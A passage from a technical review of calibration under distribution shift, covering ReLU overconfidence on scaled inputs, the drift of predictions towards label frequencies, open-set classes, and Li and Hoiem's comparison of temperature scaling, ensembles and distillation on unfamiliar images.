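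The answer then depends on how tightly the training data constrain the adversary. In a small two-class example in the same paper, fixing only the averages of the input's coordinates gave a log loss of 0.74 on the shifted inputs, where a 50/50 prediction scores 1. Adding the averages of second- and third-order terms reduced the loss to 0.53. But *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) reports that with high-dimensional inputs the method can be so cautious that its predictions become uniform and therefore uninformative. *Density-Softmax* (2023) also multiplies the logits by a density, and cites Liu and colleagues' result on uniform predictions in support.

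### The average case

If a classifier's labels are right 85% of the time at some degree of novelty, it gets the best expected score under a proper scoring rule by reporting 85% confidence. The table shows the expected loss for a two-label classifier that is right on 85% of such inputs and always reports the same confidence.

| Confidence reported | Expected log loss | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
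| 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 70% | 0.484 | 0.300 |
| 85% | 0.423 | 0.255 |
| 95% | 0.493 | 0.275 |
| 99% | 0.699 | 0.294 |

Both losses are lowest when the classifier reports 85%. The extra loss from reporting anything else is a divergence, which measures how far the report is from the truth. For a strictly proper score, the divergence is zero only if the two are equal, according to *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025). But which wrong report is worse depends on the loss. Reporting 99% is slightly worse than reporting 50% under the log loss, because the 15% of labels that are wrong each incur a loss of 4.6, but it is much better under the Brier loss.

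A classifier should lower its confidence on novel inputs only as much as its accuracy falls on them. If it is right on 96% of familiar photographs, 93% of slightly unusual ones and 85% of very unusual ones, its average confidence on the three groups should be 96%, 93% and 85%. If a camera adds a watermark that makes every photograph look novel but the classifier is still right on 96% of them, its average confidence should stay at 96%.

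The mixture formula fits this rule once we replace 1/K, for the top label, with the classifier's actual accuracy a on unfamiliar inputs:

confidence = P(familiar) × confidence if familiar + P(unfamiliar) × a.

In the four-label example, a = 25% gives the earlier figure of 46%. If the classifier is right on 81% of unfamiliar inputs, its confidence on the same photograph should be 0.3 × 0.94 + 0.7 × 0.81, or 85%. Using the uniform distribution assumes that the classifier does no better than chance outside its training data.

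The 85% is an average over a group, and the classifier can often estimate its confidence more accurately for each input. If two dogs are equally unlike the training data, but the logits are 6 apart for one and 1 apart for the other, the first label is probably more reliable. The best confidence estimate uses both the novelty and the logits.

The value of a is hard to find. Measuring it takes labelled examples at each degree of novelty, and the estimate stays accurate only if later shifts resemble the measured ones. The main attraction of the worst-case answer is that it needs no such data. Liu and colleagues point out that many different distributions can lie outside the training domain, and that trusting the network's usual prediction there can lead to arbitrarily bad results. Someone with no evidence about accuracy under shift has little basis for reporting 85%.

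Wanting to avoid serious errors does not by itself justify lower confidence. If a classifier gives a diagnosis 85% probability, a doctor who needs 95% certainty before operating can hold back, while one choosing a harmless cream can go ahead. If the classifier reports 25% to be safe, it misleads both. The probability should reflect only the evidence about the label, and each user should weigh the harm of a mistake when deciding what to do. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether to use worst-case reasoning, and warn that all such approaches have their own problems.

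### Uniform probabilities or training frequencies

*Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that when an input carries no information about the label, a classifier should predict the label frequencies in its training data rather than uniform probabilities. The proof assumes that unfamiliar inputs are statistically independent of the known classes, so by Bayes' rule the input doesn't change the probability of each label. A classifier trained on 900 cats and 100 dogs would then answer 90% cat and 10% dog, which is also the best prediction it could make if it had to give the same one for every training photograph. If the training classes are balanced, the label frequencies are uniform.

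Whether a classifier should predict the training label frequencies or a uniform distribution depends on whether those frequencies still hold in use. If 90% of the training photographs show cats and the rest show dogs, and the unfamiliar photographs have the same mix, predicting the training frequencies gives an expected log loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for the uniform distribution. If the classifier moves to a kennel where 90% of the unfamiliar photographs show dogs, the expected loss from predicting the training frequencies rises to 2.08, while the loss for the uniform distribution stays at 0.69. Training frequencies often reflect how somebody collected the data, so they are a reasonable choice only where the mix of labels is likely to carry over.

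Jiang and colleagues tested their idea on detection, with a 101-layer network and a very unbalanced sample of ImageNet. They reduced the novelty detectors' scores for inputs whose softmax probabilities resembled the training frequencies. Averaged over four sets of new-class images, this raised the AUROC of ODIN from 0.61 to 0.78 and that of the energy score from 0.60 to 0.73. For maximum softmax probability, they subtracted each class's frequency from its probability, which raised the AUROC only from 0.600 to 0.607. These results support using the frequencies as a reference point for detection. They can't show how confident the classifier should be, because no label in its list is correct for the new-class images.

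Networks partly behave as the frequency argument predicts. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (2024) reports that when a detector mistakes images from new classes for familiar ones, the network tends to label them in line with the training frequencies. The labels are spread almost evenly over the classes for images that the detector correctly identifies as new.

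### What the fixed label set hides

Suppose a classifier can output only the labels cat, dog and rabbit, and a photograph has a 30% chance of showing a cat, 10% a dog, 10% a rabbit and 50% a fox. The three output probabilities must add up to one, so even an ideal classifier that keeps them in the right proportions divides each by 0.5 and outputs 60% cat, 20% dog and 20% rabbit. In general, if a known label has true probability p and the missing classes have total probability m, the classifier outputs p/(1 − m) for that label. Hsu and colleagues' formula for confidence has the same form.

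A blurred photograph that certainly shows one of the three known animals, with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, produces the same output as the photograph of the possible fox. However, "cat" is right 60% of the time for the blurred photograph and 30% of the time for the possible fox. No adjustment of the three output probabilities, such as temperature scaling, can recover this difference, because scaling them to add up to one removed it.

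The 60% is the correct probability that the animal is a cat, given that it is a cat, a dog or a rabbit. A user needs this number when someone has already ruled out other animals. Otherwise, the probability that the label "cat" is right is 30%.

Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, call this the closed-world assumption of the softmax, and they replace the softmax with a separate yes-or-no question for each class. The probability of class k becomes 1/(1 + exp(−z_k)), where z_k is that class's logit. The probabilities no longer have to sum to one, so a classifier with three classes can report 30%, 10% and 10%, or a probability near zero for every class. On corrupted CIFAR pictures, whose labels remain valid, these classifiers were about as accurate as softmax ones and better calibrated. The version that did best on those pictures, which computes its logits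 from distances, was poor at detecting inputs from new classes because it gave them much the same scores as familiar pictures it had mislabelled. Padhy and colleagues also found it hard to train from scratch on ImageNet's thousand classes.

Another solution adds one output for "none of these" and trains it on unrelated images. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the ideal classifier of this kind gives each known label its familiar-data probability times P(familiar), and gives the extra output the rest. In the four-label example, the top label gets 28.2%, each of the others 0.6%, and "none of these" 70%. The mixture formula splits that 70% equally among the four known labels, adding 17.5 points to each, so more than a third of its 46% confidence in the top label comes from the chance that the input is unfamiliar. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained both kinds of classifier in the same way,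 the two detected unfamiliar images about equally well.

A classifier with an added "unknown" output must be trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs. For this reason, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests both approaches on plant diseases, treats this classifier's performance as a kind of upper bound.

A classifier without a "none of these" output cannot distinguish "probably not this label" from "no label fits". If it has four animal labels, it may give each one a probability of 25% for a photograph that certainly shows one of the animals but is too unclear to tell which, and also for a photograph of a pizza. The problem is worse with two labels, because lowering the probability of "dog" from 90% to 20% raises that of "cat" to 80%, even if the photograph shows neither.

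*Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) separates ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones by returning a set of labels. For each class y, it estimates p(x | y), the density of the input x within that class, and includes the class if the density is high enough. A photograph that could be a cat or a dog gets both labels, and a pizza can get an empty set. The method guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. A pizza may still get a label, because the density estimates can be high for inputs from a completely different source.

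## What ordinary networks do far from their training data

Ordinary training scores a network only on familiar inputs, so its confidence on unfamiliar ones is a by-product. Two findings about this confidence seem to conflict. Scaling an input up without limit makes the confidence of many networks approach 100%. But blurring, distorting or redrawing a picture tends to move a network's probabilities towards the label frequencies in its training data, which usually lowers its confidence.

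### Scaling an input up

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's logits are a linear function of its input plus a constant. The units therefore divide the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula.

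Take an input x and multiply every number in it by a factor α that keeps growing. The scaled input moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it, so the moving input can't leave a region and return to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of label k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where the weights v_k and the constant a_k no longer change. The gap between the logits of labels k and j is

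α(v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j),

which grows in proportion to α. Softmax confidence depends only on such gaps, so it approaches 100%. Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every x, on the condition that no two labels have identical weights in any region. They can hardly imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition.

Temperature scaling only delays overconfidence until α is larger. If the gap between the logits in a two-label classifier is 0.5α, confidence is 62% at α = 1, 92% at α = 5 and 99.3% at α = 10. With a temperature of 2, confidence reaches 99.3% at α = 20. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the overconfidence to training that settles on one set of weights and ignores the uncertainty about them. Its remedy is to account for that uncertainty.

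A softmax output does not by itself make a network confident far from its training data. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that each shrink with distance from one training example. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so each of the K labels gets a probability close to 1/K.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a photograph can't be scaled without limit. Hein and colleagues tested the idea on images anyway, searching for the smallest scaling factor that made a classifier 99.9% confident about an image of random noise. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. They then reduced every value above 1 to 1, which made the images valid again. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of them, depending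 on the classifier, still got more than 95% confidence. Multiplying a noise image by 28 and capping its values at 1 turns about 96% of them into 1, so the house-number classifier typically assigned a digit with very high confidence to a nearly white picture.

Real photographs had a milder effect. The CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence fell from 95% on its own test images to 80% on house numbers, 76% on CIFAR-100 and 74% on photographs of classrooms. Those last three figures are still far too high for pictures that mostly have no correct label.

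### Drifting towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) propose in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that this fall in confidence is part of a more general pattern. As high-dimensional inputs become less familiar, a network's output tends to approach the "optimal constant solution", the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network ignored its input. This output depends on the loss function, and they tested three loss functions.

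| Loss | What the network outputs | Best constant output |
|---|---|---|
| NLL for labels | A probability for each label | The label frequencies in the training data |
| NLL for a number, such as a person's age | A mean and a standard deviation | The average and spread of the training values |
| Squared error on rewards | The expected reward for each action | The average reward for each action |

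The experiments used convolutional networks and transformers trained on eight datasets. The shifted test sets included CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, sketches and paintings of ImageNet objects, clip art of household items, animals from unseen subgroups of the training classes, skin lesions from patients in another country, blurred faces, and Amazon reviews by new customers. Most of these inputs are unfamiliar but still have valid labels.

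To measure how unfamiliar an image test set was, Kang and colleagues computed features with a separate network pretrained on ImageNet and trained a linear discriminator to tell the features of the test images from those of the training images. The shift score is the probability the discriminator gives that an image is from the test set, averaged over the test images. It is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if the discriminator separates them perfectly. For text, they used a small language model. A test set that is easy to tell apart from the training data is not always hard to classify. A test set of only beagles would score high for a classifier trained on twenty dog breeds, but the classifier would probably label them well.

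In general, the higher the shift score, the closer the predictions were to the best constant. This held for all three losses and both kinds of network. The evidence from reviews is weaker than the rest because Kang and colleagues enlarged the shift by keeping only reviews the classifier got wrong. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar inputs. The regression results are stronger evidence because the predicted standard deviation grew, whereas it would have shrunk if unfamiliar inputs simply made every output smaller.

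Each layer multiplies the features it receives by a matrix of weights and adds biases, which are constants that don't depend on the input. After training, the features of familiar inputs lie mostly along the few directions that the weights amplify. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so the product is smaller, and this shrinkage builds up from layer to layer. When Kang and colleagues rotated handwritten digits and added noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, they found that stronger distortion reduced the norm, or length, of the features in the later layers.

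When the features are small, the output depends mostly on the biases. Kang and colleagues calculated what their networks would output if the features in a late layer were zero, and the result closely matched the best constant prediction. This makes sense for a classifier, because biases that reproduce the label frequencies are a good starting point, and the features can then add evidence about each input.

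Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier was trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs, so its biases are equal, and a photograph's features put the logit for "dog" 3 above the logit for "cat". The classifier is 95% confident in "dog". If the features shrink to a third of their length, the gap falls to 1 and confidence falls to 73%, the same confidence as at a temperature of 3. Now suppose 90% of the training photographs were cats, and the biases put "cat" 2.2 ahead. If a dog's features add 5 to the logit for "dog", the classifier is 94% confident in "dog". If those features shrink to a fifth of their length, they add only 1, and the classifier is 77% confident in "cat". As they shrink towards zero, its confidence in "cat" rises to 90%. Shrinking features therefore move the output towards the label frequencies, which lowers confidence only if no label is very common.

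Kang and colleagues prove parts of this for simplified ReLU networks trained in very small steps. Training drives each weight matrix towards responding to a single direction, so features outside that direction nearly vanish. The final bias depends only on the training examples nearest the boundary between the two labels. It reflects the overall label frequencies if those examples have the same mix of labels as the rest, but the proof does not guarantee that they do.

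Later studies disagree about how often features shrink. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with only two features before the logits, so they could plot the features directly. The features of house-number images clustered near zero. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, argue that this pattern appears mostly in simple networks trained for a long time and doesn't hold generally. They found that in some large ImageNet networks, the feature norm varied widely even among familiar images, both between and within classes.

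Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. They altered handwritten digits adversarially, changing the pixels in whatever direction increased the network's loss. The discriminator rated these digits as unfamiliar, but their features were larger than those of ordinary digits and the predictions were further from the label frequencies. Another network, which estimated age from faces, gave estimates closer to the average age when the pictures were blurred, but further from it when they contained specks of impulse noise. The specks raised the estimated age, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Both exceptions fit the mechanism, because blur removes the cues that a network responds to, while specks and adversarial changes can add to them.

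### When answering pays

The best constant output also determines what a system does when its predictions drift. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task in which a correct label earns +1, a wrong one costs 4, and abstaining earns 0. If a label is right with probability p, the expected reward for giving it is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 5p − 4.

This is positive only if p is above 80%. At 90%, an answer earns 0.5 on average, and at 70% it loses 0.5.

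One experiment compared two systems on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets. An ordinary classifier always gave its most probable label. The other system predicted the reward for each label and for abstaining, then chose the option with the highest prediction. A correct label earned 1, a wrong label earned −4, and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common labels, the average reward for choosing a given label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. A reward predictor that drifts towards these averages on unfamiliar inputs therefore abstains more often, even without training on such inputs.

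The reward predictor and the classifier earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the shift grew, the reward predictor abstained more often and outperformed the classifier by a wider margin. It came fairly close to an "oracle", a classifier that Kang and colleagues calibrated on labelled examples of the shifted data and allowed to abstain when its confidence fell below the ideal threshold.

The comparison doesn't show that ordinary classifiers are unsuitable for this task. Kang and colleagues didn't test a classifier that abstains below 80% confidence without calibration on shifted data, and its confidence would have drifted down too. The mechanism also doesn't ensure that predictions drift at the same rate as accuracy falls. If they drift faster, the reward predictor abstains on inputs it would have classified correctly, and if they drift more slowly, it keeps making mistakes that it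 could have avoided by abstaining.

### Why both results hold

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, consider both results correct, each in its own setting. They say that outputs grow without limit in regression networks with few inputs and no normalisation layers, while in networks with many inputs, distant data points push the features towards a region where the network outputs little more than its biases. They also point out that softmax probabilities can't diverge, but Hein's theorem is about softmax classifiers, whose logits can grow without limit while the probability stays below 100%.

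The more important difference is the direction of the shift. In a ReLU network, doubling a large input roughly doubles its features, so scaling strengthens every cue in the input, whereas blurring a photograph or replacing it with a sketch weakens or removes cues. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) made this distinction in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, before Kang and colleagues' study. They argue that drawings of networks with two inputs have misled researchers, because scaling is the most obvious way to produce an outlier in two dimensions but has no natural counterpart for images, text or audio. Kang and colleagues' proofs also exclude scaling inputs without limit, because they assume that every input has length at most 1.

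Pearce and colleagues also measured how much growing confidence affects novelty detection on ordinary image benchmarks. They trained an 18-layer network on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. A score based on softmax probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.884, compared with 0.926 for a density model of the same features. They attribute the difference of 0.042 to high confidence outside the familiar features and to familiar images with uncertain labels. The density model was still 0.074 below a perfect score, which they attribute to unfamiliar images whose features overlap with those of familiar ones.

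Bounded inputs make runaway confidence less likely but don't prevent it, as the nearly white pictures show. The risk is greater for inputs without natural limits. A blood test classifier that receives one measurement a thousand times too large, because it was entered in the wrong unit, is close to the situation in Hein's theorem.

Layer normalisation stops a network's outputs from growing without limit. For each input, it subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so making a large input ten times larger hardly changes what the next layer receives. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses the predictions of infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error, averaged over random starting weights. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make these predictions grow without limit.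 A single such layer anywhere in the network keeps them within a bound that depends on the training data but not on the input. In small experiments with one input variable, networks without the layer continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while those with it soon levelled off.

A two-label classifier can be 99.995% confident even if the gap between its logits never exceeds 10. Ziomek and colleagues warn that a bounded prediction need not be correct, since the true trend may continue. Batch normalisation, which rescales values using averages from the training data, doesn't guarantee a limit on the logits of distant inputs. Normalisation also doesn't explain the drift towards the best constant, because Kang and colleagues found that features shrank in much the same way with layer normalisation, batch normalisation or neither.

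Rocha and colleagues consider drifting towards a constant the more dangerous behaviour in some respects, because a plausible mid-range value arouses less suspicion than an absurdly large one. That concern is fair for regression, but for a classifier trained on balanced labels the drift is safer, because the user can see the low confidence. If 90% of the training labels were "cat", however, the classifier can give an unfamiliar photograph a 90% probability of "cat", which looks like an ordinary prediction.

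### An extra class for distant inputs

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add a "none of these" class whose logit grows faster than the others. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the features. The logit of the extra class is a weighted sum of their squares, with weights that must be positive:

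z_extra = Σ_i w_i f_i² + b, with every w_i > 0.

If scaling an input by α gives a known label a logit of 2α and the extra class a logit of 0.1α², the known label leads by 20 to 10 at α = 10, the two are equal at α = 20, and the extra class leads by 90 to 60 at α = 30. Rashid and colleagues prove that with this design no known label's probability approaches 100% as an input grows without limit, whatever network computes the features. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class eventually becomes the most probable one in almost every direction. The second proof relies on the features growing without limit, so it doesn't apply to networks whose layer normalisation keeps the features bounded.

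The guarantee doesn't specify how far away the extra class takes over, and it doesn't cover inputs near the training data. For those, the method depends on training the extra class with 300,000 unrelated images. The table shows the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as familiar when 95% of familiar inputs are accepted. The distant inputs are noise images scaled up by a factor of 10,000. The realistic figures are averages over six test sets, some of which are noise within the normal pixel range.

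| Network | CIFAR-10, distant | CIFAR-100, distant | CIFAR-10, realistic | CIFAR-100, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Ordinary "none of these" class | 20% | 20% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| "None of these" class with squared features | 0% | 0% | 6.0% | 25.9% |

Squaring the features removes the errors on distant inputs. On realistic inputs it makes no clear difference, because the gaps between the two kinds of extra class are smaller than the variation between runs. The improvement on those inputs comes from the extra class and the unrelated images used to train it.

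An extra class can also take probability away from a correct label, because a corrupted photograph of a dog may resemble the unrelated images. As the corruption of CIFAR-10 images became more severe, ECE rose most for the ordinary classifier and second most for the classifier with an ordinary extra class. Rashid and colleagues also trained a network normally and then fine-tuned it with the squared-feature class, and it stayed better calibrated than both. Outlier Exposure, which has no extra class, was the best calibrated of the four.

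## An experiment on unfamiliar inputs that have a correct label

Measuring how often a classifier is right on unfamiliar inputs requires labelled examples. Li and Hoiem collected such examples for four tasks and compared several ways of improving confidence estimates, in a study first posted in 2018 and published in 2020 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. Their experiment imitates a common commercial situation, in which developers train a classifier on data they can easily collect and customers use it on a much wider range of inputs. The developers of a face classifier, for instance, may have few photographs of children or old people.

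### Four tasks with unfamiliar test images

For each task, Li and Hoiem divided labelled photographs into a familiar set, which they used for training, validation and testing, and an unfamiliar set, which they used only for testing.

| Task | Labels | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male, female | Faces aged 18 to 59 | Faces under 18 or over 59 |
| Cats and dogs | Cat, dog | 20 dog breeds and 9 cat breeds | 5 other dog breeds and 3 other cat breeds |
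| Animals | Mammal, bird, fish, herptile (reptile or amphibian) | Half of the ImageNet classes in each group | The other half |
| Objects | Which of twenty kinds of object are present | Photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset | Photographs from the COCO dataset |

The object task has the mildest shift because both datasets come from the photo-sharing site Flickr and differ mainly in who collected them and when.

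The study leaves out images of new classes, such as pizzas, which have no correct label to score answers against. Li and Hoiem wanted to improve a classifier's answers on unfamiliar images, not to have it withhold them.

The classifier was a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network with 18 layers. Li and Hoiem first trained it on Places365, a large collection of photographs of scenes, and then adapted it to each task. A network first trained on ImageNet, a common choice, would already have been trained on the animal classes that were supposed to be unfamiliar.

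### Confident errors

Li and Hoiem introduced E99, the error rate among predictions made with at least 99% confidence. A calibrated classifier that makes 2,000 such predictions should get at most about 20 of them wrong. At the rates they measured for gender recognition, about 9 would be wrong on familiar faces and about 120 on unfamiliar ones.

The table shows results for a single uncalibrated network. In each cell, the first figure is for familiar images and the second is for unfamiliar ones.

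| Task | Label error | ECE | NLL | E99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2.8% → 14.7% | 0.013 → 0.109 | 0.083 → 0.542 | 0.5% → 6.0% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.6% → 9.5% | 0.010 → 0.078 | 0.053 → 0.423 | 0.4% → 5.3% |
| Animals | 10.4% → 29.1% | 0.048 → 0.187 | 0.326 → 1.128 | 1.3% → 8.7% |
| Objects | 19.5% → 45.5% | 0.005 → 0.010 | 0.086 → 0.128 | 0.2% → 0.5% |

The network made more mistakes on unfamiliar images, but its confidence barely fell. If it was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For gender, that gives about 98.6% on familiar faces and 96.2% on unfamiliar ones. Confidence therefore fell by about 2 points while accuracy fell by 12. The drift towards the label frequencies that Kang and colleagues described may have occurred here, but it was far too weak to keep the network calibrated.

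The object task is an exception. Its label error more than doubled, measured as one minus the mean average precision, which reflects how well the network ranks photographs for each object. Li and Hoiem suspect that part of the increase arises because some objects are rarer in COCO. ECE stayed at 0.01 or below, so a change of dataset doesn't always ruin calibration.

### Comparing the remedies

Li and Hoiem compared five methods with the uncalibrated network:

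- **Temperature scaling** uses one temperature, fitted on familiar validation images.
- **An ensemble** averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting points. If seven of them give "dog" 99% and three give "cat" 99%, the ensemble is only 70% confident in "dog".
- **Distillation** trains one network to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities on the training images, which avoids running ten networks for every input.
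- **G-distillation** also trains the network to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities on extra unlabelled images, such as photographs of celebrities for the gender task.
- **The Bayesian model**, a method by Kendall and Gal, randomly switches off some of the network's units, repeats the prediction several times and averages the results. It also learns how noisy its logits are.

The next table shows how much each method reduced NLL, first on familiar images and then on unfamiliar ones. A negative figure means the method did worse than the uncalibrated network. The ensemble and the Bayesian model also use temperature scaling.

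| Method | Gender | Cats and dogs | Animals | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 12%, 26% | 23%, 30% | 13%, 23% | 0%, 0% |
| Ensemble | 24%, 33% | 40%, 46% | 22%, 32% | 4%, 4% |
| Distillation | 8%, 33% | −13%, 22% | 7%, 24% | −1%, 5% |
| G-distillation | 13%, 38% | −18%, 27% | 14%, 26% | −2%, 5% |
| Bayesian model | 17%, 26% | 17%, 26% | 16%, 24% | 0%, 0% |

A temperature fitted only on familiar images also improves calibration on unfamiliar ones, but by less. On the first three tasks, temperature scaling reduced ECE by 64% to 75% on familiar images and by only 20% to 37% on unfamiliar ones. When Li and Hoiem plotted the losses for a range of temperatures, the best temperature for unfamiliar images was higher than the fitted one. Raising the fitted temperature would have improved results on unfamiliar images and made results on familiar images only slightly worse.

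The calibrated ensemble was the most reliable method overall, though Li and Hoiem's conclusion that it is the best on every measure is slightly too strong. G-distillation had a lower NLL on unfamiliar faces, and temperature scaling alone had a lower ECE on familiar faces and animals. The ensemble reduced ECE on unfamiliar images by 29% to 57% on the first three tasks, but little of this reduction came from better labels. On unfamiliar faces, it made as many mistakes as the single network but was less confident in them.

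In some cases, calibration also helped more than using extra networks. On unfamiliar faces, one calibrated network had an NLL of 0.400, while ten uncalibrated networks had 0.455. Combining calibration with ten networks lowered the NLL to 0.363 but took ten times as much computation as one network.

Li and Hoiem had hoped that distillation would give one network most of the ensemble's benefit, but the results disappointed them. In their appendix, they show why they expected it to work, using artificial data with only two input features. A network distilled only on familiar points failed to copy the ensemble elsewhere, while G-distillation, which used extra points spread over the whole area, matched it closely. With two features the area is small, and extra photographs can't cover the space of possible images nearly as densely as those points covered it.

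The distilled networks also show a weakness of E99. A network can make almost no errors at 99% confidence and still be badly overconfident at 90%, which E99 doesn't measure. G-distillation reduced E99 on unfamiliar faces to 0.12%, far below the 1% limit, but its ECE was still 0.075.

### A temperature that depends on novelty

A single temperature treats an unseen breed just like a familiar one. Li and Hoiem therefore tried novelty-weighted scaling, which raises the temperature for inputs that look novel:

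T(x) = T₀ + T₁ · novelty(x).

The novelty score came from ODIN. It was rescaled so that the 5th percentile of the training data became 0 and the 95th became 1, and values outside that range were clipped to 0 or 1. For example, if T₀ = 1.5, T₁ = 1, and the logits for "dog" and "cat" are 3 apart, the classifier is 88% confident when the novelty is 0 and 77% when it is 1.

Li and Hoiem chose T₀ and T₁ by trying many pairs on the validation set and keeping the best. The best T₁ was usually zero, which reduces the formula to ordinary temperature scaling. On gender and animals, the two methods have identical results to every digit reported.

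The validation set contains only familiar images, and adding more of them would not show how much less confident the classifier should be on unfamiliar ones. Suppose the classifier is right on 88% of the familiar dogs with a novelty of 0 and on 88% of those with a novelty of 1, which are odd-looking photographs of familiar breeds. The best fit is then T₀ = 1.5 and T₁ = 0. But if the classifier is right on only 77% of unseen breeds with a novelty of 1, these need a temperature of about 2.5.

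To test this explanation, Li and Hoiem "cheated" (their word) by tuning the methods for gender recognition on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar faces. Novelty-weighted scaling then had an NLL of 0.297, compared with 0.313 for the calibrated ensemble and 0.328 for plain temperature scaling. If these figures refer to unfamiliar faces, as they appear to, most of the gain came from the tuning data, which lowered the NLL of plain temperature scaling from 0.400 to 0.328. Making the temperature depend on novelty lowered it by another 0.031.

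Two details of the method may also have limited it. The cut-off gives a face unlike anything in the training data the same temperature as a familiar face in the top 5% for novelty. With only two labels, ODIN's score depends on the gap between the two logits, just as confidence does, apart from the effect of its small change to the pixels. The novelty score could therefore add little to the confidence on the gender and cat-or-dog tasks. Later methods use distances in the network's features instead.

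Li and Hoiem advise developers to use calibrated classifiers, preferably in an ensemble, and to collect a small validation set from a different source than the training data. Collecting a useful validation set is hard, since a set of old people's faces, for example, gives only indirect evidence of how well a classifier will do on children's faces.

### The worst-case advice on real data

These results also show how much higher the NLL would have been if the classifiers had followed the worst-case advice and given every label the same probability. Uniform probabilities have an NLL of ln 2 (0.693) with two labels and ln 4 (1.386) with four. The table compares these values with the NLL of other answers on the unfamiliar images. It omits the object task because a photograph can contain several of the objects, so that task isn't a choice of one label.

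| Answer given on unfamiliar images | Gender | Cats and dogs | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform probabilities | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Uncalibrated network | 0.542 | 0.423 | 1.128 |
| The network's label, always with confidence equal to its accuracy | 0.417 | 0.314 | 0.922 |
| Temperature fitted on familiar images | 0.400 | 0.295 | 0.866 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 0.363 | 0.229 | 0.772 |

Uniform probabilities do worse than even the overconfident network on all three tasks. The network was right on 71% to 90% of the unfamiliar images, and a uniform answer discards that information.

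The third row follows from the label error alone. A classifier that is right on 85.3% of unfamiliar faces and always reports 85.3% confidence has an NLL of 0.417, well below the uncalibrated network's 0.542. A user who knew only the overall accuracy on unfamiliar faces would therefore do better to use that accuracy than the network's confidence. After temperature scaling, the confidence is worth using again, because it distinguishes easy faces from hard ones.

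The comparison slightly favours the uncalibrated network. Li and Hoiem limited every probability to between 0.001 and 0.999 before computing NLL, which capped the NLL of the network's most confident errors at 6.9. The shifts were also fairly mild, and uniform probabilities would do better where the network's labels were little better than guesses.

### Larger tests and larger models

The study is small by current standards. The animal task had only 3,200 training images, and the gender dataset had 15,699 faces in all. The amount of training data affects how much the members of an ensemble disagree. Li and Hoiem repeated the gender task with a 161-layer network and reached the same conclusions, but neither network resembles the large pretrained models that developers now adapt to new tasks.

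Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, ran a much larger version of the breed experiment. They call it the first systematic study of calibration on unseen subtypes, although Li and Hoiem had asked the same question. Their largest dataset has 25 broad categories, such as dogs, fruit and footwear, with 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 others for testing. A 50-layer network trained from scratch correctly classified 91.0% of images from familiar subtypes but 60.7% of images from unseen subtypes. Its average confidence fell less, from 93.4% to 82.3%.

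A temperature fitted on familiar subtypes was again too low for unseen ones. It was between 1.2 and 1.7 across the datasets, while the unseen subtypes needed about 2 to 3. Using the higher temperature on every image would have raised the ECE on familiar subtypes to about 0.10. A system would therefore have to detect which images were unfamiliar, and the novelty scores tested were poor at this. On the largest dataset, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.72 and Mahalanobis distance had 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

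Su and colleagues also corrupted familiar images with noise, blur and similar distortions until accuracy fell as much as it did on unseen subtypes. The corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 points for unseen subtypes. A clear photograph of an unseen animal still contains strong cues, some of which point to the wrong category.

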